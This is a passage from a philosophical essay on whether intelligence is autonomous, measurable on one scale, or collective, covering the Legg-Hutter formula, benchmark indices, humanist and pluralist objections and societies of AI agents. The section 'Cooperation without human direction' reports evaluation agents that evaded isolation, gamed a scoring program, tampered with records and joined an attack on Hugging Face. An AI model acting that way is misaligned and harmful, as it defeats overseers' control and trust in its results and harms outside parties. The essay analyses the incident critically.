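One objection to the argument against autonomy is that its evidence about culture counts against self-sufficiency, but not against the operational autonomy that companies mostly want. The best reply is that the two are connected in practice, because a machine that learnt from people's work will fall behind as that work changes. Software that prepares tax returns, for example, can work without supervision only until the law changes and it needs new information. Siddarth and colleagues could also reply that they are recommending cooperation, not proving that independence is impossible. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the conclusion depend on the task. The rules of Go change very little, so AlphaGo Zero could go on playing well for decades. Researchers have to observe whether each system needs outside help, because they cannot deduce it from the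 social origins of intelligence.

Another objection is that the argument confuses how an ability began with how it works now. Naming the engineers who designed a bridge doesn't make it less able to carry traffic. Similarly, listing the people who contributed to a language model doesn't settle what the model can do by itself today.

A pluralist can answer that critics are looking at too small a system for too short a time. A single copy of a model may work alone for an afternoon, but the company behind it keeps collecting new text, paying people to rate answers and training replacements. The system that improves over several years is the whole arrangement of machines, workers and users. If that arrangement is the real problem-solver, as the navigation team was on Hutchins's ship, data workers' labour is part of how it operates, not just part of its history.

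This is the best version of the pluralist argument, and it often correctly describes a company's progress. But a large enough group needs little from outsiders, and humanity as a whole has no other agents to learn from except animals. Its past members taught its present ones, but they belong to the same group. If intelligence belongs to groups, then humanity looks very nearly autonomous. A pluralist can accept this and sensibly reply that the objection was always about the parts. Whether an intelligence depends on others is then partly a matter of where someone draws its boundary, so anyone who calls a system autonomous, or denies that it is, should first specify what belongs to the system and how long it has to manage without outsiders.

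## Is intelligence a single, value-free quantity?

If intelligence were a quantity like mass, one scale could rank people, ants, companies and programs, and nobody's values would affect the result. The most ambitious attempt at such a scale is a formula that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They surveyed about 70 definitions from psychology and AI and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

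### A score for any agent

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, she should always guess one head. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change her guess. An environment includes a goal because it determines what earns a reward.

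The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where

- *π* is the agent, understood as a rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far;
- *μ* is an environment, and the sum Σ covers every environment that a computer could simulate and that never pays out more than 1 in total;
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment;
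- *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a *reference machine*, an idealized computer with its own programming language.

The term 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit needed to describe the environment. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about one in a million.

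There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Anna's and Ben's rules for "add 2" both fit the numbers up to 1000, but an intelligence test would accept only Anna's, because it is simpler. Similarly, agents that expect the simpler rule score higher under Legg and Hutter's weights.

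Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence because it can only play chess. It ranks below a trivial program that records how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one. Legg and Hutter consider this reasonable, since they want to measure general ability. They are less sure how people would score. Human brains are specialized for human senses, so people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

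The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every environment it might be in and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, partly because no program can compute *K*. It also starts out knowing nothing about Earth. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out, nobody would want it to drive their car, although it would do better than Google's self-driving system in environments unrelated to driving. Legg and Joel Veness later acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that the formula isn't suitable for testing real agents directly. But a definition can be correct even if nobody can apply it exactly, so a more serious question is whether the formula gives a single answer in principle.

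### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose two agents have the following scores in three environments:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Total with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

With the first set of weights, A's total is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.65, and A is ahead. With the second set, B is ahead, although neither agent has changed. A leads whenever the first weight is more than 1.2 times the second.

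In Legg and Hutter's formula, two weights like these swap if the first environment's shortest program becomes one bit longer, which halves its weight, and the second's becomes one bit shorter, which doubles its weight. Program lengths depend on the reference machine. If the machine's language has a built-in command for chess, for example, chess becomes a simple environment and Deep Blue's score goes up.

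Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the ranking. They hoped the effect would be small for very capable agents, as long as the machine itself was simple. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that it can be as large as anyone likes. Their argument works even for an agent that does nothing:

1. Take an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but pays no reward ever again once the agent does something.
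2. Choose a reference machine that describes this environment with a very short program, so that it has nearly all the weight.
3. An agent that acts now loses almost everything, so doing nothing earns a score as close to the maximum as the designer of the machine wants.

They showed in a similar way that AIXI scores close to zero on some machines. They concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

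A realist can reply that nobody would choose such a strange machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a natural one. An attempt to define naturalness by how easily machines can simulate each other failed. Requiring the machine to be simple doesn't help either, because someone has to choose another machine on which to measure its simplicity.

Comparing only agents whose ranking doesn't depend on the weights would avoid the problem. If agent A did at least as well as agent B in every environment and better in some, A would rank higher with any weights. But Leike and Hutter also proved that this never happens across all computable environments, because there is always some environment that rewards exactly what B does. It can happen within a limited set of environments, such as those that occur on Earth or those that matter to an employer, but then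 the ranking depends on people's reasons for choosing that set.

### Ants in the desert

The formula assumes that a single number can summarize success in very different environments. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Ninell Oldenburg, Ruchira Dhar and Anders Søgaard treat this assumption as a mark of *intelligence realism*. Realists believe that one universal process underlies all intelligence, that science can discover it, and that people can rank systems by how closely each one approximates it. *Intelligence pluralists* hold that each kind of intelligence makes sense only in the surroundings where it developed, and they regard rankings of different kinds of system as impossible or meaningless.

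Pluralists' main example is the desert ant. When an ant leaves its nest to look for food, it keeps track of how far and in which direction it has walked. If it goes 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, it can run straight back to the nest, 50 metres away. This works well in a desert without landmarks, but in a forest full of obstacles an animal does better by remembering landmarks. Pluralists conclude that the best method of navigation depends on the place.

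A realist can say that both animals are solving the same problem, finding the way home, under different conditions. In Oldenburg and colleagues' account, the pluralist replies that this shared problem exists only for the human observer, who has imposed it on two unrelated kinds of behaviour. That seems too strong. If experimenters move a desert ant somewhere else on its way home, it runs to where the nest would have been and then starts searching. The ant has a nest to reach and can fail to reach it, as a bird or a robot can.

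But this doesn't make all navigators comparable on one scale. To decide whether the ant or a forest bird is the better navigator overall, someone has to choose how many deserts and how many forests to include in the test. The ant and the bird are in the same position as agents A and B.

Pluralism also has a problem, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If intelligence is any way of coping that works in its own surroundings, then every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that researchers might do better to ask about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to others or how efficiently it works.

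Pluralists can avoid this result by claiming only that the word "intelligence" covers several abilities, not all of them. Sprinters, gymnasts and weightlifters are all athletic, though no scale ranks them all, but a limpet that clings successfully to its rock is not. Dumouchel (2019), in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, takes a similar view. He describes human intelligence as a cluster of abilities and AI as a loose collection of techniques that imitate some of them. He allows comparisons of particular abilities, such as diagnosing cancer, but no overall comparison. He also thinks it misleading to ask whether AI can surpass people, since it obviously can in some respects. For example, nobody would have built computers if they calculated as slowly as people do.

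### Scores that rise together

How different abilities are weighted matters less if the same systems do well at all of them. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed in the early twentieth century to a general factor, *g*. Language models show a similar pattern on *benchmarks*, the standard sets of questions and tasks researchers use to compare them. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that one combination of scores accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation between models on a group of common benchmarks.

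The research organization Epoch AI uses this pattern in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The method gives each model a capability *C*, and gives each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α* that reflects how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty *D* of 140 and a slope *α* of 0.1. A model with a capability *C* of 130 should score about 27 per cent on it, and one with a capability of 150 about 73 per cent. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores. This makes it possible to compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they took.

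The evidence for a single ability is that one number predicts many scores fairly well, though not all of them. The index alone isn't evidence, because it would produce one number per model even if the scores were unrelated. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch looked for further patterns in the scores. The second largest pattern separated out models that were relatively good at long tasks with software tools but relatively weak at mathematics and at interpreting images. He called it "Claudiness" because many of these models were versions of Anthropic's Claude. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) had already found that three factors explained the scores of 29 models better than one.

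This is a good reply to a pluralist who says that overall rankings of language models are meaningless. If a new model beats an old one on nearly every benchmark, it will come out ahead with almost any sensible weights. However, the reply doesn't establish that a single process produces all the scores. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that factor analysis, the statistical method behind *g*, can show that a common cause would explain a pattern but can't rule out other explanations. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson described an alternative in 1916. If there were 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test drew on 50 of them at random, any two tests would have about 25 abilities in common, so their scores would correlate at about 0.5 even without any general ability.

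Even if scores on different tests rise together because of a real common cause, that cause need not be an ability. Among children between 4 and 14, the taller ones read better, because height and reading skill both increase with age. Language models in a collection similarly range from small and old to large and recent, and companies have usually improved the recent ones at many things at once by using more data and computing power. The pattern also covers only the tests that researchers chose and the models that can take them. It leaves out AlphaGo Zero and desert ants, for example, because neither can answer questions on a reading test.

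A realist can find the index useful without settling what causes the pattern. It can summarize how language models compare on tasks like those in the benchmarks, just as a price index can summarize prices even if they don't all measure a single thing. The index is much weaker evidence that one scale ranks every intelligent system.

### A thick concept

Even if benchmark scores were perfectly correlated, people would still have chosen the benchmarks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that values always affect such choices because intelligence is a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates, like "cruel" or "healthy". To call a remark cruel is to say that it hurt someone and to criticize it. Similarly, they say, anyone who assesses intelligence must judge which kinds of behaviour are desirable.

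Critics find value judgments in definitions that look purely technical. In 2023, a group of researchers proposed "levels of AGI" to give the field a common language, but left out physical tasks without explaining why. Under their scheme, a system that can write a cookbook is more advanced than one that can cook. That year, two other researchers declared that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, while admitting that the models struggled with arithmetic and factual accuracy. Their claim makes sense only if arithmetic and accuracy are less important than what the models did well.

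Someone who thinks intelligence is purely descriptive can point out that people call a poisoner intelligent without approving of him. Defenders of the thick concept can answer that these people admire his skill but not his use of it. That is plausible for ordinary speech, but a scientist can still define a narrower term that leaves the admiration out. Legg and Hutter tried to do this, and claimed that their measure was free of bias towards any culture or species. But they still needed a reason to prefer some weights to others. They appealed partly to what people generally consider rational and to what intelligence tests reward, and both involve ideas about good thinking.

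Measurements of intelligence can depend on values without being arbitrary. "Healthy" is a thick concept too, but a doctor who says that a patient's lungs are unhealthy may be right. People who disagree about whether cooking matters can still agree on how many meals a robot burned. Values affect what goes into the measure and how much each part counts, but once those are set, the score is a matter of fact. So a company can report a benchmark result accurately and still mislead people by calling it the model's intelligence.

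### Individuals and isolated tests

The choice of who or what takes the test affects the score. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of individualism. *Ontological individualism* treats intelligence as a property of individuals, such as one person or one model. *Methodological individualism* is the practice of testing agents without others to interact with.

Individualism about intelligence can mean attributing intelligence only to individuals or assessing it in isolation, and people can reject either view and keep the other. An admiral who has a navigation team work out a position without outside help is testing a group in isolation, while a teacher who watches how one pupil contributes to a class project is assessing an individual working with others. Bostrom rejects the first kind of individualism, since he thinks firms, countries and even humankind can have intelligence.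 The pluralist objection that writers on superintelligence think only about individuals is therefore wrong about Bostrom, one of the best known of them.

The Legg-Hutter formula doesn't require either kind. Its agent could be a committee, and its environments could contain other agents who help, bargain or cheat. But most benchmarks test one model alone. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that this is one reason AI systems cause unexpected harm after release, when they interact with people the tests left out. This is a practical argument for testing humans and AI together, whether or not groups are the true bearers of intelligence.

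### Judging which goals are worth pursuing

The formula also leaves out any judgment of the goals, which come from the environment. Legg and Hutter observe that an agent in complete control of its own rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to taking drugs. Their measure therefore works only if something other than the agent sets the goal, so it can't assess goal autonomy.

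Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the assumption behind this the *instrumentality thesis*, the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has. They contrast it with a conception of intelligence that includes working out which goals are worth pursuing. A machine that was intelligent in this second sense might question or refuse an instruction. The program managing the hospital waiting list, for example, might object to removing patients who miss a phone call.

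Some writers treat Bostrom's orthogonality thesis as another name for the instrumentality thesis, but the instrumentality thesis is about what intelligence is, while the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. The orthogonality thesis might be true even if intelligence includes judging goals.

Even if Bostrom's sand counter became an excellent judge of goals and understood why medicine is worth more than counting sand, it might still go on counting. A smoker may likewise sincerely judge that smoking isn't worth it and light another cigarette. If so, great intelligence, even in the richer sense that includes judging goals well, is compatible with having a pointless goal. To refute the orthogonality thesis, a humanist has to add that anyone who fully understands that a goal is worthwhile will be moved to pursue it. Some philosophers believe this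 about moral judgment, but others point to people who seem to know what is right and don't care.

A humanist could instead require an intelligent agent to act on its judgments as well as make them. The sand counter then isn't fully intelligent, and the orthogonality thesis is false by definition. Bostrom's worry remains, because a machine that predicts and plans superbly could still cover a beach with counting equipment even if people didn't call it intelligent.

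The humanist has a better argument about vague goals. A sand counter needs no judgment about ends, because everyone knows what counts as a grain. A head teacher who wants to run a good school has to decide what a good school is before she can plan, and she will probably revise her answer as she goes. For goals like this, skill at choosing means can't be separated from some understanding of ends, so a test that always supplies a precise goal leaves out a large part of what makes people good at their work. Bostrom can accept this too, because understanding what people want from a school doesn't require wanting it, just as a confidence trickster often understands his victims' values very well without sharing them.

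So the orthogonality thesis holds up better than the idea that intelligence is only skill at reaching given goals. Whether engineers should build machines that judge goals for themselves is a further question, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that it is a matter of values. Such a machine could refuse good instructions as well as bad ones. To test its judgment, people would have to use goals they already consider worthwhile, and they don't all agree on those.

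## How the humanist and pluralist objections differ

Humanist and pluralist critics often make their case together, because both think that people learn too little from a machine's score. But neither objection implies the other. The humanist objection concerns what gives success its value and words their meaning, while the pluralist objection concerns what intelligence consists of.

A person can accept either the humanist claim about value or the pluralist claim about intelligence while rejecting the other. People could each work out alone how to farm, count and build, without ever copying each other, yet care about nothing except the life they share when they sing together in the evenings. The humanist claim would be true of them, and the pluralist claim would be false. A biologist, on the other hand, might believe that all intelligence belongs to groups, and also that a dinosaur's pain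 was bad long before there were people. She would accept the pluralist claim and reject the humanist one without contradicting herself.

The word "social" makes the two objections easy to confuse. If Raz is right that some values need social practices, nobody could excel at opera without a society, but it doesn't follow that the talent belongs to the society. For example, Mozart composed *Don Giovanni* in an art form that many people had created.

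| | Humanist objection | Pluralist objection |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Value and meaning | What intelligence consists of |
| Key premise | Value and meaning depend on human life | Intelligence belongs to groups, cultures and institutions |
| What would refute it | An achievement whose worth owes nothing to human life | An intelligent agent that owes nothing to others |
| Superhuman performance | Worth having only if people have reason to want the result | The work of many people, and likely to improve with more cooperation |
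| Machine communities | No value or meaning of their own, unless they share in human life | Possibly intelligent, as human groups are |
| Remedy | Keep human purposes and judgment in charge | Spread work and decisions among many people and systems |

A better benchmark score would not refute either objection, because a humanist can still ask why the task matters and a pluralist can ask who else contributed.

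### Three test cases

Suppose a program starts from the axioms of arithmetic, runs for a year in a locked room and prints a proof that mathematicians had long sought. A simple checking program confirms every step.

For pluralists, this program is much like AlphaGo Zero. People supplied its axioms and design, but nobody helped it during the year. So only a pluralist who considers dependence on others part of intelligence itself would have to call it unintelligent.

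Humanists can accept that the proof is correct but question the choice of theorem, asking why it is worth proving. A program could print true statements such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 1 = 3 forever, and nobody would want most of them. Mathematicians value a theorem because it explains other results or answers a question they care about. A realist can reply that some theorems really do connect more of mathematics than others, and that a program might detect this. But someone still has to decide that the program should look for those connections.

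Suppose a woman grows up in a village and then lives alone in the mountains for forty years. In her thirtieth year there, she invents a way of storing snow so that she has water in August. She also composes songs that nobody will hear. Most humanists can accept that the water and her songs have value, because they matter in a human life. Only a humanist who thinks that other people must sustain a value would have to say that her songs had become worthless.

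Her case is harder for pluralists to explain, because the villagers who taught her to speak and to build had nothing to do with the snow store. A pluralist could answer that she thinks by arguing with people she remembers, which may be true, but she is still the one doing the arguing.

Finally, suppose thousands of machines outlive humanity. They repair each other, teach new machines, dispute proofs and invent a game that no human ever played. This society has everything a pluralist looks for in an intelligent group. Real groups of AI agents have already shown a little of this behavior. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites research in which populations of agents without a leader developed shared names for things, and also collective biases. It also cites work linking dense communication between agents to settling on a scientific idea too early. Agreeing on names is a long way from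 having a culture, but human groups also develop collective biases and settle on ideas too early.

Humanists disagree about the surviving machines. If only human practices can create value, the new game has none, however seriously the machines take it. A humanist who follows Raz can grant that the game has value, like the aliens' art of smells, provided that the machines can recognize and respond to value. If nothing matters to them, they are only moving pieces according to rules. The pluralist objection doesn't help decide between these possibilities, because a group can solve problems together whether or not its members care about anything.

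### Humanists, pluralists and writers who are both

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, and Glen Weyl, an economist who also co-wrote *How AI Fails Us*, have reasons to accept both objections. Their 2020 WIRED essay, *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology*, opens with the fear that China will win a race to superhuman intelligence because it can collect more data and direct resources centrally. As the title suggests, Lanier and Weyl reject the idea that AI is simply a technology that one country can develop first.

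Lanier's other writing shows how the two objections fit together. In *The Myth Of AI* he compares AI to a religion in which people think they are serving a god but are really serving its priests. Translators supply the examples that make automatic translation possible, and the profits go to whoever runs the computers. The pluralist complaint here is that a machine gets credit for abilities that many people produced.

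But Lanier also distrusts collectives. According to the magazine America, his book *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) attacks a proposal by Kevin Kelly of *Wired* to merge all the world's books into one. Lanier thought this would crush the individual author and, with it, freedom of thought. A pluralist who cared only about pooling knowledge could welcome the single book. One who thinks groups do better when their members disagree would have doubts about it, but not for Lanier's reason, which is to defend each person's own voice.

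Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, uses "humanist" more loosely. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he describes superintelligence as AI that far exceeds human performance, and he wants Microsoft to build it. He calls it humanist because it stays controllable and serves people. In an article for Project Syndicate, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he recommends superintelligence for particular fields rather than a system that endlessly improves itself for whatever purpose it arrives at, and he says it must always remain subordinate to humanity. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Charts Ambitious AI Vision Beyond OpenAI* notes that he explicitly rejects open-ended autonomy.

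So Suleyman still measures machines against people, as the autonomy framing does, but he doesn't treat a lack of human oversight as progress. Nor does he claim that intelligence makes no sense apart from human life. His humanism is a view about whom AI should serve, and it is also a company's promise. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability, but the company had only just announced the team that would have to make that sacrifice.

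A pluralist would ask who gives the orders. Humanity as a whole can't instruct a machine, so in practice Microsoft's managers, its customers and governments would, and they want different things. A system could completely obey a few of these people and do nothing for the others.

The philosopher Benjamin Bratton objects to humanism itself. In a talk published by Antikythera, the research programme he leads, he criticizes the idea that AI does or should mirror human beings. He notes that AI is condemned in popular AI ethics for reflecting an unjust society, and in popular discussions of *alignment*, the effort to make AI act on human values, for being dangerously unlike people. Both criticisms can be true, but if AI already copies people's prejudices, it is doubtful that making it more like them would help.

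Bratton accepts alignment as a practical way to make machines do what people intend, but he rejects the human self-image as a long-term guide. People learned from telescopes that they were wrong about their place in the universe, and he expects them to learn from AI that they are wrong about their own minds. He therefore wants alignment in both directions, with AI learning from "culture's wisdom" and culture adapting to what AI reveals.

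Humanists can accept much of this. Suppose an AI system showed that witnesses' memories are far less reliable than courts assume. Judges would have a reason to change the rules of evidence, but only because they already care about convicting the right person. People would correct their beliefs and still decide for themselves what to do. Bratton needs a further argument to show that culture should sometimes change its deepest aims to suit a machine's discoveries, and he admits that nobody can know in advance what those discoveries will be.

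### An intelligence explosion made of many minds

An *intelligence explosion* is rapid growth in intelligence that occurs when machines begin to improve themselves or each other. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that leading figures in the industry thought this had begun. People often picture this as a single mind becoming vastly superior to everyone else.

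Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) think this picture is almost certainly wrong. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, a short article in *Science*, they do expect an explosion, but in a society of people and AI agents. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of joining minds together. Primates became cleverer as their groups grew. Language let people accumulate knowledge over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do more than their members understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not know how the whole economy worked, but the system he served could manage it.

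Evans and colleagues write that in the next stage, billions of people will work with hundreds of billions of agents or more. One person may direct many agents or share an agent with many other people. An agent with a hard task can copy itself, give each copy a part of the work and combine the results. Evans and colleagues say that most minds in this society won't be biological. They are therefore thorough pluralists who don't share the humanist objection, although they want people to stay involved.

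Their history is better evidence that groups matter than that their forecast is right. A chimpanzee brought up in a human family doesn't learn to write, so joining a clever society isn't enough without the right kind of brain. Engineers can also improve a single model much faster than evolution improved brains, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. The difference between one mind and a society may matter less than it seems. If one company ran a million copies of the same model with the same goal, outsiders might find it hard to tell the copies from a single powerful agent.

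### Debate inside a single model

Evans and colleagues claim that even a single model contains a society. Their evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on. The study is about *reasoning models*, language models that write out a long stretch of working, called a trace, before they answer.

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions to two reasoning models and four ordinary ones. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, counted four signs of conversation in the reasoning traces: questions with answers, changes of viewpoint, conflicts between viewpoints and reconciliations. Traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were 34.5 percentage points more likely to contain questions with answers than those from DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on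 the same base, and 21.3 points more likely to contain changes of viewpoint. For the other reasoning model, QwQ-32B, the differences from its ordinary counterpart were 45.9 and 37.8 points. These figures control for the greater length of reasoning models' traces.

To find out whether conversation actually helps, they used 1,024 number puzzles. A typical puzzle asks for 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is

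(30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32

They worked with a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, derived from DeepSeek-R1. Inside it they found a pattern of activity that goes with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". When they strengthened this pattern, the model solved 54.8 per cent of the puzzles, up from 27.1 per cent. When they pushed the pattern in the opposite direction, it solved 23.8 per cent.

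They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on these puzzles, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58 per cent, and it began to question and contradict itself more. In another test, they first trained versions of two models on worked solutions to the same problems, written as either dialogues or monologues. After 40 steps of further training, one model reached 38 per cent with dialogues and 28 per cent with monologues. After 150 steps, the other reached 40 per cent with dialogues and 18 per cent with monologues.

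This is good evidence that models do better on such puzzles when they doubt their first ideas, but weaker evidence that they contain a society. The study counts "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives, but a person doing a crossword alone might say the same thing. The surprise pattern also made the model check its results more often, which would help with number puzzles whether or not several voices were involved. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational patterns helped by only about 4 points more than strengthening random patterns unconnected with conversation.

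Kim and colleagues tested their judge on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned words to the right person 82 per cent of the time with two speakers and 69 per cent with four. This accuracy is respectable, but it can't be measured the same way on a model's trace, which has no real speakers to check the judge against.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn against treating traces as human-like thought. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) adds that a trace can improve a model's answers without meaning what it appears to mean. Kim and colleagues are fairly careful, and decline to decide whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion. The article in *Science* makes the bolder claim that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the models' advantage on hard problems, but the direct intervention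 was on a small model solving one kind of puzzle.

Even if models reason by debating with themselves, this helps pluralists less than Evans and colleagues suppose, because a model that supplies its own critics needs other agents less. If internal debate makes a model a society, then the woman in the mountains would be one too when she argues with herself. Pluralists can define "social" this way, but they then lose their reason for saying that a machine can't do well alone.

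Debates between separate models have had mixed results. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes a test in which ten copies of a small reasoning model read each other's answers over three rounds. On one set of hard questions, accuracy rose from 85 per cent for a single copy to 90 per cent, but the debate used 14.6 times as much text. The reasoning model changed its answers only 2.2 to 6.1 per cent of the time, compared with 42 to 90 per cent for ordinary models of similar size. The paper attributes much of the ordinary models' switching to conformity. Ten copies of one model probably also share its blind spots, so comparing answers helps them less than it would help ten different people.

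### Cooperation without human direction

Agents can cooperate effectively on things that nobody wants them to do. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could find and exploit software weaknesses. It meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from each other, but they found a way to communicate on an unauthorized message board. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's account in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

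Greenblatt, one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents found a general way to cheat in the test within four hours. They then spent days working together on tricks to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with records. According to the copy of METR's post on beSpacific, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The post says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. This is better than a company's report on itself, though the investigators still depended on OpenAI for access.

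People had built the agents, written the test and decided what would earn a high score, but no person directed the attack. The agents gained a lot of operational autonomy as a group by cooperating. The incident isn't evidence of goal autonomy, because they seem to have been pursuing a score that people had set up.

This case is awkward for pluralists who recommend cooperation as a safeguard. Siddarth and colleagues hoped that systems embedded in a community would be less likely to pursue a misleading measure too far, but here a community of agents pursued one together. About 500 of the agents took no part in the attack, but that doesn't mean any objected. Siddarth and colleagues can fairly reply that they meant communities that include people. If so, the safeguard comes from the people and what they care about, not from cooperation itself. A humanist would add that a score obtained by cheating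 was never a worthwhile success.

Evans and colleagues propose what they call *institutional alignment* for societies of agents. They compare the usual method, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, to a parent correcting a child, and they doubt that it can work for billions of agents. Besides good character, human societies rely on courts, markets and offices, whose roles and rules remain when the people change. Evans and colleagues want similar institutions for AI, in which some systems check others and people hold some of the roles. For example, a labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring program for discrimination.

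The July incident strengthens the case for studying how agents behave in groups. It also exposes a weakness in the proposal, because agents meant to check each other might collude. Evans and colleagues say that a courtroom works because its roles are well defined, whoever fills them. But a court has the same roles when its judge is bribed. Institutions depend partly on people who would be ashamed to take the bribe or afraid of prison, and nobody has shown that AI agents have an equivalent of that shame or fear. The call for AI systems with different values to watch each other is sensible, but someone still has to choose the values and find out whether the systems hold them.

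### From autonomy to centralized power

Siddarth and colleagues draw a political conclusion from the pluralist objection. They argue that the pursuit of autonomous machines concentrates power:

1. If people judge a machine by what it achieves alone, its makers have a reason to put as many resources as possible into the machine and to involve as few people as possible.
2. A small group therefore comes to direct an enormous investment.
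3. The group's values spread with its systems, and everyone else has less say in how technology develops.

Their main example is GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. They say Microsoft put $1 billion into its development in a single year through OpenAI, which had about 150 employees, or nearly $7 million per employee. They calculate that Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, had roughly the same ratio of investment to staff in 1975. They also rewrite OpenAI's mission as a promise that "universal central planning" will benefit all of humanity.

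Siddarth and colleagues go too far when they say in their introduction that the vision of autonomous intelligence "necessarily implies" centralized decisions. A farmer who buys a self-driving tractor and can repair it herself has a more autonomous machine but answers to no one new. Cooperation doesn't prevent centralization either. A social network depends on what millions of people write, but its owners decide what everyone sees. Siddarth and colleagues' weaker claim, that centralization is a practical consequence, is easier to defend, because very large models are expensive and few organizations can pay for them. But the expense would centralize control even if companies advertised the models as tools for teamwork.

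The comparison with Soviet planning is partly right. Planners in Moscow couldn't know what every factory and farm needed, so in practice other people made many of the decisions. A company that sells access to a model doesn't have to know what each customer needs, because the customers decide what to ask. But the company decides what the model will refuse to do, how much it costs and when to withdraw it. This gives the company a great deal of power over people who depend on the model, though it isn't running a command economy.

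Siddarth and colleagues also give a better reason to connect autonomy with power when they remark that replacing people would make sense for a technical elite that wanted to be independent of the rest of society. A factory owner has to listen when workers threaten to strike, but can ignore them if machines can do the work. The paper cites research by one of its authors, Daron Acemoglu, with Pascual Restrepo. They found that new kinds of work in the United States roughly made up for the work that machines took over between 1947 and 1987, but not afterwards. They attribute 50 to 70 per cent of the rise in wage inequality to automation, most of it older than today's AI.

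This argument is about operational autonomy and doesn't need the pluralist claim that intelligence is collective. That claim would even weaken it, because people would keep some bargaining power if machines always needed them. The danger is greatest if machines can work alone. Autonomy makes it easier to concentrate power, but whether anyone does depends on laws, cost and who owns the machines. A cooperative, for example, could own them and share the income.

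Siddarth and colleagues propose an alternative, digital plurality, which has three commitments. *Complementarity* means that technology should work with people and institutions rather than replace them. A video call, for instance, lets people do more together without imitating any human ability. *Participation* means that technology should help people discuss and choose their goals as well as reach them. *Mutualism* means that different technologies and institutions should build on each other, so that no single approach has to win. These technologies and institutions include citizen science, locally run computer networks and design projects in which future users take part.

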